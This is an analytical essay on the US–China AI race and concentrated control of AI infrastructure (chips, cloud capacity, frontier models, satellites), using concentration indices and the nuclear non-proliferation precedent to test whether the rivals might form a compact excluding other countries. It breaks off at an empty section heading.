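# The US–China AI Race and Concentrated Control of AI Infrastructure

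## The argument that an AI race ends in a compact

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and both their governments and their companies compete in what commentators call the AI race. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal describes the field as bipolar: in May 2025 the two countries together had about 90 percent of the world's AI computing clusters, measured by performance. Both governments support their industries at home, restrict what they sell to each other and court other countries as partners and customers.

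Some writers expect the AI race to end in a compact between the United States and China that leaves everyone else outside. A compact is an arrangement, written or tacit, by which the holders of a technology limit or share out access to it. The outsiders would be third countries, meaning all other states, along with their companies and researchers. *Emerging US–China power axis*, an opinion piece in the Indian newspaper The Navhind Times, captures the general suspicion when it describes cooperation between the two powers in 2026 as, at best, a private bargain with hidden drawbacks for outsiders.

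For AI, the argument has five premises:

1. Advanced AI depends on a few scarce inputs.
2. Racing pushes states and firms to gather those inputs.
3. The leaders come to fear outsiders and accidents as well as each other.
4. Each leader can deny the other something it needs.
5. A deal that preserves both positions therefore becomes cheaper than a fight to the finish.

The leaders could agree to a truce to avoid a ruinous race and still let everyone else buy chips and models freely. They would agree to keep others out only if they also feared what others would do with the technology.

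### The layers of AI infrastructure

Engineers speak of an AI "stack" because each layer depends on the one below. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026), an analysis for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, finds near-monopolies at every layer and concludes that no state other than the US and China can realistically secure independent access to all the layers.

Chips are the base of AI infrastructure. Engineers train an AI model by running huge quantities of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until its output improves. This takes thousands of specialised processors working in parallel, and the computing power they supply is called compute. Nvidia, an American company, designs most AI chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, and ASML, a Dutch company, makes almost all the lithography machines that print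 circuits onto silicon. Each company controls a chokepoint, a stage of the supply chain with so few suppliers that they can cut others off. ASML's machines also contain American parts, and Späth writes that US officials can threaten to withhold them to press the Dutch government to refuse export licences for China. An export licence is permission to sell a controlled product to a named foreign buyer. China has its own chokepoint earlier in the supply chain, where it refines the rare earths used in electronics.

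Most users of AI don't own such chips but rent time on them from cloud providers, companies that run their own data centres. Users need the chips to train models and, increasingly, to run them, which engineers call inference. Späth cites a forecast that inference, about a quarter of data-centre demand in 2025, will overtake training by 2030. Renting makes it easier to cut users off, because a cloud provider can close an account within a day, whereas a government will struggle to recover chips it has let go abroad.

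All this equipment produces AI models. A frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, usually stays on its developer's servers, and customers use it over the internet. This let the US government cut off foreign users in June 2026. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy 2026) recounts that the American developer Anthropic had just given governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries access to its most advanced model, Mythos. Less than two weeks later, the US government directed Anthropic to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited public version. It also barred a rival developer, OpenAI, from releasing GPT-5.6 to the public. It later lifted both restrictions. No government could do the same with an open-weight model, because anyone with suitable hardware can download its trained parameters and run it. A commentary in Caixin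 Global, a Chinese business publication, points out that nobody can recall the weights after release.

Satellites fit the argument less well, because a country can train and run AI without satellites of its own but not without chips. Satellites do connect users whom cables do not reach, and they supply images that military AI systems search for targets. Their operators need radio frequencies and orbital positions, which governments file with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency. But *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) cites a 2013 estimate that roughly 300 undersea cables carry 97 percent of intercontinental internet traffic.

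### Weaponized interdependence

In their article, the political scientists Farrell and Newman explain how a commercial network becomes an instrument of state power. A network consists of nodes, such as banks or internet exchanges, and the ties between them. Newcomers tend to connect to nodes that already have many ties because they can reach other users there, so a few nodes grow into hubs that carry most of the traffic. Businesses connect this way for efficiency, with no political purpose. But every hub falls under some state's jurisdiction, and that state can use it to watch the traffic. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people can observe everyone else. The state can also shut others out of the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect.

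SWIFT, the messaging service banks use to arrange international payments, is one of their two main examples. A group of European and American banks set it up in the 1970s because they worried about depending on a rival system that a single New York bank was building. In 1977, about 500 firms in 22 countries used it. By 2016 it had some 11,000 member institutions in more than 200 countries, and a bank could hardly do without it. The US government and its allies could read the messages and cut countries off, as long as they agreed.

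A state needs both jurisdiction over a hub and laws and agencies that let it give orders to whoever runs the hub. Farrell and Newman found that the US government could oblige American internet companies to hand over information but had no institutions for demanding that they cut other states out. The June 2026 order to Anthropic suggests that it now has some such institutions for frontier models. TRENDS Research & Advisory's *The Compute Hierarchy* extends this reasoning to the big cloud providers, which can observe what passes through their systems and refuse service.

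The 2019 article comes close to predicting a compact when it says that a small number of states controlling the key hubs may need to coordinate to exploit them. Americans and Europeans had to agree over SWIFT because both had some control over the same network. The nearest parallel in AI is the United States with the Netherlands and Taiwan, which hold successive stages of one supply chain. The United States and China mostly hold different chokepoints and use them against each other, so it would be a mistake to read a deal between them into the article's remark. The theory more easily explains an American-led club of chip suppliers than a joint US–Chinese one.

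Chokepoints also weaken over time. Before the First World War, Britain had a near monopoly over the communications that world trade relied on, and Germany responded by trying to develop wireless. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* states the general rule that leverage disappears as soon as the target can buy the same thing elsewhere at a similar price. Späth reports that former ASML engineers in Shenzhen have reverse-engineered the company's most advanced type of machine, though in June 2026 it was unclear whether the copy fully worked. A power that is losing its leverage has good reason to bargain early, though its rival may therefore prefer to wait.

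### Why rivals might settle

The premise that racing makes states gather up the inputs is shakier than it looks. According to Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan describes a race between two "AI stacks", in which the American aim is to have as much of the world's AI as possible run on American models and hardware. A country that wants customers has to sell. Racing of this kind puts chips and models into third countries, though on terms that leave the seller some control. (Whether China is racing in the same sense is itself in dispute.)

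The fear of outsiders has better support. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* argues that the two "AI superpowers" share an interest in preventing AI-enabled attacks by non-state groups. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) notes that great powers have long kept nuclear material and chemical weapons from terrorists, and proposes doing the same with AI chips and with systems that could be turned into weapons. Officials have also begun to describe the two countries as a pair. In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called for transparency between "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers", as Sedensky (2026) reported in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*. But keeping chips from a terrorist group is very different from keeping them from a country such as Brazil. The compact argument works only if the leaders come to treat other countries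 as they treat terrorist groups, or if controls strict enough to stop terrorists also restrict everyone else.

It is now hard to deny that each side can hurt the other. Fishman argues in *Foreign Affairs* that a chokepoint requires a near monopoly and that both powers have one: Nvidia holds more than 85 percent of the market for AI chips, and China refines roughly 90 percent of the world's rare earths. In Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, Farrell cites a speech in which US Secretary of State Marco Rubio said China had "cornered the market" for rare earths. Farrell concludes that the United States must adapt to a world where other powers also have chokepoints.

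Whether each side then prefers a deal to a fight depends on how it judges its odds. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI argues that racing loses its appeal near parity, because each country has to take the possibility of losing seriously. Suppose, for illustration, that winning is worth 100 and permanent domination by the rival is worth −100. A country with a 90 percent chance of winning values the race at 80 (0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100). At even odds the value is zero, before subtracting the cost of racing, and a cautious government would take almost any settlement instead. An essay in Lawfare adds the danger of war, since a side that falls behind has reason to attack before the leader's advantage becomes permanent. It concludes that both countries would probably do better to call off the race and obtain decisive AI at the same time, which would preserve the balance between them.

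But both governments have to believe they are at parity. A government that thinks it is well ahead has little to gain by agreeing to a compact, and one that does agree has to trust the other to stop racing. *America and China are weighing co-operation and competition* describes people in both countries quietly considering guardrails amid general distrust.

### Three outcomes that look alike

Quite different arrangements can leave a company in Nairobi unable to buy the chips it wants. Which arrangement is responsible matters for the argument, though it may hardly matter to the company.

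*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) drafts an explicit agreement, meaning one with parties and a text. Under it, the United States would lose its technological lead, and the parties would have to verify one another's compliance. The paper offers a staged path to adoption, since nobody expects governments to adopt the full agreement immediately.

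Tacit parallel policy involves no written agreement. Each government restricts exports or models for its own reasons, and the effects on outsiders add up. The Wire's *Seven Signs That the US and China Have Already Divided the World* suggests that the whole relationship may already work this way, as a respectful division of the world without an alliance. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) offered a gentler version, arguing that, for now, it matters far more that both countries get better at AI safety than that they agree to do the same things. Parallel policy is the hardest outcome to judge because similar restrictions can arise without any agreement, just as two neighbours may both lock their doors at night. The governments have a tacit compact only if each one's restraint depends on the other's, so that if one drops its restrictions, the other has reason to do the same.

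Two separate blocs would be a different outcome, in which each power concentrates control at home and offers access to its friends. The United States has built a supply-chain coalition, Pax Silica, and China has launched the World AI Cooperation Organization. A country that both blocs want can bargain with them, though one that neither wants is as badly off as it would be under a compact. Kazakhstan joined the American group in June 2026 and signed up as a founding member of the Chinese one three weeks later (Chan and Tang, 2026, *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn*). A compact between the leaders would reduce or eliminate this bargaining power.

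### Rival predictions

The race could instead end with one side winning. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) presents the US choice as unilateral advantage or a control regime that includes China. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a "monopoly" strategy, in which a single project secures sole control of advanced AI, but objects that China would not stay passive while this happened. In Winter-Levy's account, fast progress combined with a large gap between the best systems and cheap or open alternatives would favour a winner. The US government would then have the motive and the means to restrict access, and outsiders would face a single gatekeeper even without a compact.

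Others expect the technology to spread. Späth writes of a "rubber-band dynamic", in which open models have repeatedly closed most of the gap to the frontier within months, and thinks most states can get AI that is good enough for their purposes without building frontier models. The pattern may not last, because leading developers are trying to stop rivals from copying their models. The Caixin commentary takes a position in between, arguing that governments can count chips and stop them at a border, but that capability spreads through open weights and through distillation, the training of a cheaper model on a stronger one's outputs. If so, the compact argument could hold for chips but not for models.

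The rivalry may also continue without a compact. *Why China Rejects Trump's 'G2'* (The Daily Signal, 2025) predicts two techno-economic blocs and years of relations closer to conflict than to friendship. *The G2 that isn't and India's strategic opportunity* (Sengupta, 2026) argues that American leaders now want a "G2", meaning joint leadership by the two powers, while Chinese leaders have lost interest. Restrictions also lead to more restrictions. Tsinghua CISS, a research centre in Beijing, notes that US officials have considered extra security reviews of Chinese models, that a Chinese government database reported a backdoor vulnerability in Anthropic's Claude, and that Alibaba banned internal use of the model. It warns that more such measures could undermine the AI dialogue that both governments have agreed to restart.

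### Four questions for every case

Four questions separate a compact from these alternatives:

1. Are both the US and China parties?
2. Does it limit what outsiders can get?
3. Is it checked or enforced?
4. Has it held when one side could gain by breaking it?

Both countries are parties to a joint summit statement on safety, but it may take nothing from anyone else. American export controls take a good deal from others, with China as their target rather than a party to them. Segal warns that large technology firms could themselves cut weaker states off from data, compute or models in a dispute over taxes or content rules. That would exclude those states without any US–China understanding. Sharing can also serve to exclude. *IAEA Solution* (2022) models race leaders who share discoveries with laggards in order to keep them out of the race.

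Enforcement matters because a promise that nobody checks is easy to make. A better test of a compact, though a slower one, is whether each side keeps it when breaking it would be to its advantage. If compliance has never been inconvenient for either side, the two may have complied only because their interests happened to coincide.

It would count against the argument if either government dropped a restraint as soon as that was to its advantage, if each country's restrictions fell mainly on the other while third countries got more chips and better models each year, or if the two powers kept making better offers to win partners from each other. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers it plausible that a regime to restrain AI could start from a US–China agreement, with each country bringing in its allies. It says this would be harder if AI development spread to more places or if states drifted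 away from both powers. The absence of a treaty is only weak evidence against a compact, since a tacit one would leave no document. Anyone who claims that a tacit compact exists has to show that each side holds back because the other does.

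## Who controls chips, cloud, models and satellites

The argument for a compact starts from the claim that a few holders control the scarce inputs to AI. This is largely true, but the holders differ from layer to layer, and most are companies. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) breaks the supply chain into 137 elements and records where each company has its headquarters and where the work takes place. Companies based in Switzerland hold nine positions in the chain, while production in Switzerland accounts for one. Vietnam has one position through its own companies and four through activity in the country. Neither the location of a company's headquarters nor the location of the work is enough to show that a government controls the activity.

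### Chips

Estimates of Nvidia's share vary because analysts define the market differently. Capri (2026), in *The AI race isn't about models, it's about infrastructure*, gives it roughly 85 percent of the market for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which developers train most frontier models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates its share of all AI computing power, including the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, at just over 60 percent. *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of estimates by the research institute Epoch AI, puts the 2026 output of Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, at less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, measured in computing power.

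Manufacturing is even more concentrated. *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence*, a briefing from WireScreen, which sells corporate ownership data, estimates that Taiwan made about 90 percent of leading-edge AI chips in 2025, South Korea 6 percent, the United States 3 percent and China 1 percent. Only ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines needed to manufacture the most advanced chips.

AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked beside the processor and feeds it data quickly. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research firm Rhodium Group, reports that two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, have about 85 percent of this market. Micron, an American company, has the rest.

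All these holders are firms, which governments influence mainly through export licences and other regulation. In China, it is harder to separate firms from the state. WireScreen traces the ownership of nominally private chip designers such as Biren and Moore Threads to national and provincial investment funds.

If the American and Chinese governments agreed to ration advanced chips, they would also need Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands to cooperate. Capri thinks Taiwan and South Korea are unlikely to use their position to coerce other countries, because their companies earn so much from the American supply chain.

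### Computing capacity and cloud services

The newest country estimates, made by Epoch AI in October 2026, put 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips China makes itself. Epoch AI used customs records to follow chips from Taiwan, where nearly all advanced AI chips go for packaging, the step that joins processor and memory into a finished component. The gap is growing, with the United States receiving 78 percent of new capacity in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report on the same research, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026).

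The common statement that the United States and China hold about 90 percent of the world's computing power probably comes from adding two older figures. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) used public data on 500 large systems and found 75 percent of their performance in the United States and 15 percent in China. Segal gives the 90 percent figure for May 2025, and a remark attributed to Winter-Levy at a Rest of World panel in June 2026 repeats it. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper from the same month, puts the American share at almost three-quarters. That figure is also from May 2025, which fits this explanation.

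Epoch's newer shares add up to only about 82 percent, but this doesn't show that other countries are catching up, because the two studies measure different things. Pilz and colleagues counted systems they could find in public sources, which they estimate at 10 to 20 percent of world capacity. In its newer work, Epoch counts chips as they cross borders.

The Chinese share is the least certain number in either study. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures in Epoch's earlier data as a lower bound because so little information is public. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in chips with the combined computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle estimate is about a third of all the computing power in China but around 3 percent of the world's.

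Companies own most of this capacity. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. They are known as hyperscalers because of the size of their data centres. Google is the largest owner, with around 25 percent of all the AI computing power sold since 2022, and Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* attributes about three-quarters of Google's holding to chips of its own design. Google therefore depends much less on Nvidia than its rivals do, though it still needs a manufacturer for those chips. The wider cloud market, which includes ordinary storage and business computing, is also concentrated, with Amazon, Microsoft and Google taking roughly three-fifths of revenue in recent years. Chinese providers have almost no share of the AI cloud market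 outside China, as Goujon and colleagues note.

The Carnegie Endowment paper projected that the biggest American technology companies would spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, or about 2 percent of US GDP. It put total worldwide spending at almost $1 trillion.

Governments own comparatively little AI computing capacity. In the dataset of Pilz and colleagues, companies' share of AI supercomputer performance rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025. Even "sovereign AI" projects, which governments sponsor to secure domestic capacity, mostly appear to belong to companies, according to Epoch AI. It estimates that these projects made up about 15 percent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025. But a government can have power over a data centre without owning it. Capri cites the US CLOUD Act, under which American cloud providers must hand over data they control even when they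 store it abroad.

### Measuring concentration

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of each holder's percentage share. A market with one holder scores 100², or 10,000, and a market with thousands of tiny holders scores near zero. Squaring makes large shares count for much more than small ones. Under their 2023 merger guidelines, US antitrust agencies consider a market above 1,800 highly concentrated.

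Take Epoch's October 2026 shares of AI computing capacity by country:

- The United States has 72 percent, and 72² is 5,184.
- China has 10 percent, and 10² is 100.
- All other countries together have 18 percent. None has more than China, so they can add at most 164 (10² + 8²), and if many countries share the 18 percent they add very little.

The index is therefore between about 5,280 and 5,450, roughly three times the guidelines' threshold. The 2025 shares of 75 and 15 percent give an index of at least 5,850.

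The United States contributes nearly all of the total of more than 5,000 points, while China contributes 100. If the two countries had 45 percent each, their combined contribution would be lower, at 4,050. A high HHI for computing capacity is thus evidence of American dominance, not joint control. The index also does not measure whether holders cooperate or fight.

### Location, owner and chip origin

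The answer changes a great deal with the basis of the count. The table applies the same formula to the shares above.

| Basis of the count | Largest holder | Its share | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the chips, by country | United States | 72% | 5,280–5,450 |
| Owner of the chips, by company | Google | about 25% | at least 1,150 |
| Designer of the chips, by company | Nvidia | over 60% | at least 3,600 |
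| Place of manufacture, by country | Taiwan | about 90% | about 8,150 |

Ownership by company looks surprisingly dispersed. Google contributes 625 points to the concentration index, and the other four hyperscalers, with 46 percent between them, add at least 529. A customer who has a dispute with one can try another, but switching helps little if the US government gives all five the same order. All five are American, so the index for ownership by nationality is above 5,000.

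OpenAI and Anthropic are among the largest users of AI chips but own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The margins of error are wide enough that Google DeepMind may have been using more than OpenAI. Most of the world's AI computing power probably goes to other uses, according to Epoch AI, so control of frontier development is not the same as control of computing in general.

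Chinese users also use American hardware located abroad. Goujon and colleagues describe Chinese developers leasing servers outside the scope of US export controls, and Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American chips and cloud services help Chinese models spread. For example, a Chinese developer might rent an American-owned data centre in Malaysia with chips designed by Nvidia and made by TSMC. Those chips would count as American by design and ownership, Taiwanese by manufacture, Malaysian by location and Chinese by use.

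Even when AI infrastructure is counted by location, each country's share depends on the unit. China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips, 何 reports, but only about 10 percent of the computing power, because more of its chips are weak. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which uses Epoch's ownership data, puts China's share at around 11 percent when measured by the electricity the chips draw. China has three of the 60 largest AI data centres, according to Liang's *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (2026). Such sites vary widely in size. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the capacity of the largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The United States has 45 percent of all data centres by number, according to figures from the insurer Allianz Trade cited in Insurance Business' *US AI imports surge, report finds*. That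 share understates the American position in AI, because it counts a small server hall the same as Colossus 2.

The most relevant measure of control depends on what a government wants to do. It can inspect or seize chips on its own territory, and it can order a company under its jurisdiction to drop a customer, wherever the chips are. Control over design or manufacture works more slowly because it stops new shipments but leaves existing chips running. For a compact meant to keep outsiders from building up capacity, control over manufacture is probably the most important, and it is the kind the United States and China directly hold the least.

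### Models and satellites

Frontier models come closest to a two-country field. The United States released 45 notable models in 2025 and China 31, while no other country reached ten, according to the Epoch data that Goujon and colleagues use. Poleg adds up the computing power behind the models in the same database and finds that the two countries account for nearly all of it. But every model that has advanced the frontier on Epoch's combined index of benchmarks since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have followed three to fourteen months later. Private or publicly traded companies developed nearly all the leading models in both countries, and both governments have considerable, though different, powers over their release.

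A single company, SpaceX, leads in low Earth orbit satellites. The American rocket company, which has merged with the AI developer xAI, operates more than half of all working satellites through its Starlink network. China's two large planned constellations belong to state-backed companies. Here, too, control is both public and private, since operators depend on governments for launch licences and frequency filings. American technology companies also have a strong position in undersea cables. Capri credits them with 70 percent of the usable ones in 2026.

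### Where China leads

The United States and its partners are strongest in chips, cloud and frontier models, so comparing only these layers understates China's strength. Goujon and colleagues define a wider stack of eight layers and convert market shares in each to a score from 0 to 4. They group the other G7 countries and the rest of the EU with South Korea, Taiwan, Norway, Australia, Mexico and Israel as "other G7+".

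| Layer | United States | Other G7+ | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical raw materials | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Energy | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Semiconductors | 0.7 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 3.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| AI models | 2.5 | 0.2 | 2.7 |
| Connectivity | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Connected devices | 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| Applications and services | 2.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

China is the top refiner of 19 of 20 strategic materials and produces about 79 percent of the world's germanium, which is used in the optical fibres that connect AI chips. It is also the main assembly location for connected devices, including phones, drones and industrial robots, even for American and allied brands.

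China's chips limit how much it gains from its energy lead. By 2030 China should have enough spare electricity for 280 gigawatts of data centres, more than the whole G7+ group. But Huawei's flagship system needs 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's for the same amount of computing, so 280 gigawatts of Huawei systems would do only as much computing as roughly 110 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. China would also need enough chips to use that electricity.

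The American score for semiconductors is only 0.7 because the index averages manufacturing equipment, materials and fabrication but leaves out chip design, Nvidia's great strength. The score for AI models combines performance with adoption, and Chinese models do well on adoption largely because anyone can download them. Developers cannot recall a downloaded model, so the 2.7 measures reach more than control.

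The results also depend on how countries are grouped. Goujon and colleagues want the United States and its partners to act as a coalition, and they assume this in their "G7+ dominant" verdicts. On its own, the United States clearly leads in only two of the eight layers, cloud infrastructure and applications. They judge that China is the only country with a credible path to supplying nearly the whole stack for itself.

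### Economies of scale or the race

Several of these concentrations are older than the AI race. China built its position in raw materials over three decades. Goujon and colleagues explain that this position sustains itself because Chinese factories buy most of the world's magnet materials, which leaves little reason to start refining them elsewhere. Nvidia's software has a comparable effect, since developers have written their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and would have to rework them for a rival's chips.

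High fixed costs limit the number of owners. The leading AI supercomputer of March 2025 cost about $7 billion, and Pilz and colleagues found that the cost of such systems was doubling every year. If that continued, the leading system of 2030 would cost $200 billion, which very few companies or governments could afford. Pilz and colleagues trace American dominance to a lead in cloud computing and AI development that predates the US government's October 2022 restrictions on chip exports to China.

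Scale explains less about where companies build data centres than about why so few companies own them. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin, 2026), a World Bank working paper, models trade in computing services among 85 countries. It finds that production costs differ by only 12 to 20 percent, because hardware accounts for most of the cost and sells at world prices. Small differences in finance, regulation or trust can therefore outweigh cheap electricity. Geopolitical alignment with buyers is one of the conditions the paper lists, so rivalry between states can influence where companies build even without a formal ban.

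The gap between the two countries did widen after the 2022 controls. American AI companies spent five times as much as Chinese ones on data centres in 2022 and 2023, and ten times as much in 2025. Goujon and colleagues credit both the existing lead in chips and the export restrictions. The timing alone can't separate the two, because American companies also had more customers. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, Epoch AI estimates. (Low revenue may itself be partly a result of having too few chips.)

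China has 18 percent of chips but only 10 percent of computing power because its chips are, on average, weaker than the world average. Export controls are one reason they are weaker, so this gap of about eight percentage points gives a rough estimate of part of the controls' effect. It leaves out the chips that China could not buy at all. Even with 18 percent of computing power, China would remain far behind. The clearest effect of a control is on memory. Epoch expects Huawei's output to fall to around 1 percent of Nvidia's by 2028 if it cannot get foreign high-bandwidth memory.

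Five American companies increased their share of the world total by eight points in under two years, while competing with each other for the same customers and chips. Controls on China don't explain that increase. Chip supply became the main limit on new computing capacity in 2026, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS. New factories take years to build, and a shortage probably favours the biggest buyers, who can commit money early. Four or five customers already provide about half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, according to Epoch AI. This evidence suggests that economies of scale and commercial competition concentrated AI infrastructure in a few companies, and that the rivalry between governments then made its distribution between countries more unequal.

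### When rivals duplicate infrastructure

Rivalry can also lower concentration, because each side starts to make what it used to buy. China's share of world production of older types of chips, used in cars and appliances, rose from about 17 percent in 2015 to 40 percent in 2025. Since 2024 the Chinese company CXMT has raised its share of world capacity for ordinary memory chips from 10 to over 16 percent. Foreign companies still supply about three-quarters of China's chipmaking tools, but their sales there have been falling by about 3 percent a year while those of the top five Chinese toolmakers have grown by 36 percent, as Goujon and colleagues report.

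But this may not give buyers more choice. Suppose one company supplies the entire world, for an HHI of 10,000. If the world splits into two equal blocs, each with its own monopolist, the worldwide index falls to 5,000, but the index within each bloc is still 10,000 and buyers there still have only one supplier.

Mobile networks have moved partly in this direction. The Chinese government reportedly told operators to reserve at least 70 percent of their 4G equipment purchases for Huawei and ZTE, and over 90 percent for 5G. The two companies used their protected home market to expand abroad, and have made about half of all sales of 5G radio equipment outside China and the G7 since 2018. Third countries have benefited most, because they can choose between Chinese and Western suppliers while the largest markets close themselves off.

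Goujon and colleagues consider the United States the only country now able to supply AI computing to world markets on a large scale. Chinese companies' capacity grew from 244,000 H100-equivalents in early 2024 to 1.16 million at the end of 2025, according to the press figures in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*. That is more than doubling each year, but it is slower than the growth in world capacity, which Stanford HAI puts at 3.3-fold a year. A third country that wants tens of thousands of advanced chips already has to deal with American companies and the US government. For now, a US compact with China would therefore remove a potential second supplier rather than an existing one.

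## The nuclear precedent: rivals who agreed to limit access

The United States and the Soviet Union are the clearest case of rivals forming a compact. From the mid-1960s they worked together to keep nuclear weapons from other countries, even as they built up their own arsenals against each other. They used a treaty, an inspection agency and a suppliers' group, all of which still exist. Whether the leaders in AI could do the same depends on why the superpowers agreed and on how far AI resembles nuclear technology.

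### From sharing to withholding

The United States and the Soviet Union at first kept their nuclear technology secret, but in the 1950s they began sharing it with their client states. *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing* (Colgan and Miller, 2019) attributes the change to competition for those clients' loyalty. Soviet efforts to shame the United States prompted it to launch Atoms for Peace, a civilian nuclear aid programme meant to keep existing clients and attract new ones. The Soviet Union then tried to outbid it with its own programme. But such aid could also weaken each superpower's hold over the recipients. To limit that risk, the two cooperated in founding the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which uses inspections and material accounts, known as safeguards, to check whether countries are diverting civilian material to weapons. Delegates from twelve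 countries met in Washington in 1956 to negotiate the agency's statute, as the historian Elisabeth Roehrlich recounts in H-Diplo's *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017).

Agreement on weapons took longer. The US government gave its European allies considerable control over American nuclear weapons and planned a shared NATO nuclear force, the Multilateral Force. This plan blocked a treaty with the Soviet government, whose greatest fear was a nuclear-armed West Germany.

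China tested a bomb in 1964. A year earlier, American intelligence analysts had thought that India probably wouldn't respond to a Chinese test with a weapons programme, but after the test they put the chance at better than even. President Lyndon Johnson appointed a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, which concluded that the United States could still stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The political scientist Andrew Coe writes in a roundtable (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019) that the committee knew this would take Soviet help. The Johnson administration gave up the Multilateral Force, and the superpowers agreed on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which countries began signing in 1968. It recognises five nuclear powers: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to build the bomb in return for access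 to civilian nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament talks.

The treaty still let members buy plants for enriching uranium or reprocessing spent reactor fuel, the two ways of making material for a bomb. In 1974 India, which had not joined the treaty, tested a nuclear device developed with the help of civilian imports. The United States responded by bringing the main exporters together in the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The Soviet Union supported the idea early on, but France held out, and US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger complained that the Western European allies were the "most troublesome". French and West German companies had been winning contracts by offering sensitive technology and looser safeguards.

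The superpowers were slow to limit the spread of nuclear technology. In a review in *Forum, No. 8* (Gavin, Gheorghe and colleagues, 2015), Nicholas Miller finds it puzzling that they didn't set strict rules in the 1950s, when their technological lead was greatest. They acted only after the Chinese and Indian nuclear tests, when they had lost much of that lead. This counts against the idea that leaders foresee the spread of a technology and agree in time to stop it.

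### How competition spreads a technology

France and West Germany behaved like sellers afraid of losing a customer. *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe, 2019) builds a theory on this behaviour, describing a market of buyers, suppliers and "thwarters", the great powers that try to regulate it. Competing suppliers cut prices, which leaves the buyer more money for a military programme. They offer larger reactors, which produce more spent fuel from which to extract plutonium. They also relax their conditions, because a seller who insists on strict safeguards loses the contract to one who doesn't. The buyer's options multiply as suppliers enter the market. With ten suppliers, a buyer who plays four off against each other can choose among 210 sets of bidders (10!/(4! × 6!)).

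A cartel ends the bidding by holding all its members to the same rules. The Nuclear Suppliers Group restricted sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants and tightened the terms for reactors. It still allowed reactor sales because a country with only reactors cannot make bomb material. Such a cartel makes decisions unanimously, so a single objection stops a sale.

Gheorghe expects cartels to work best when one great power dominates the world. If there are two great powers, she expects cartels to work only when their rivalry is mild. Her count of nuclear states fits this prediction. Seven of the ten countries that ever built the bomb did so by 1974, during the harshest part of the Cold War, and two more followed between 1975 and 1990. Between 1991 and 2014, North Korea built the bomb and South Africa gave up its weapons.

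These totals exaggerate the change because the periods differ in length. A new nuclear state appeared about every four years up to 1974 and every eight years from 1975 to 1990. With only two cases in the later period, chance could explain much of the difference. The NPT also fits the theory poorly, since the superpowers negotiated it during the years that Gheorghe classes as intense rivalry. Perhaps a treaty is easier to agree on than a cartel, or rivalry is less of an obstacle than she thinks.

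Miller, whose book *Stopping the Bomb* was the subject of the 2019 roundtable, doubts that withholding technology achieves much without the threat of sanctions. Western European countries exported enrichment or reprocessing technology to seven countries before 1980, including Pakistan and Iraq, and he finds no clear case of a European government doing so afterwards. But no firm ally of the United States has started a weapons programme since the late 1970s, while several other countries have. The suppliers' rules applied to both groups, so the difference is better explained by the threat of American sanctions, which mattered most to countries that depended on the United States.

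### A model of collusion

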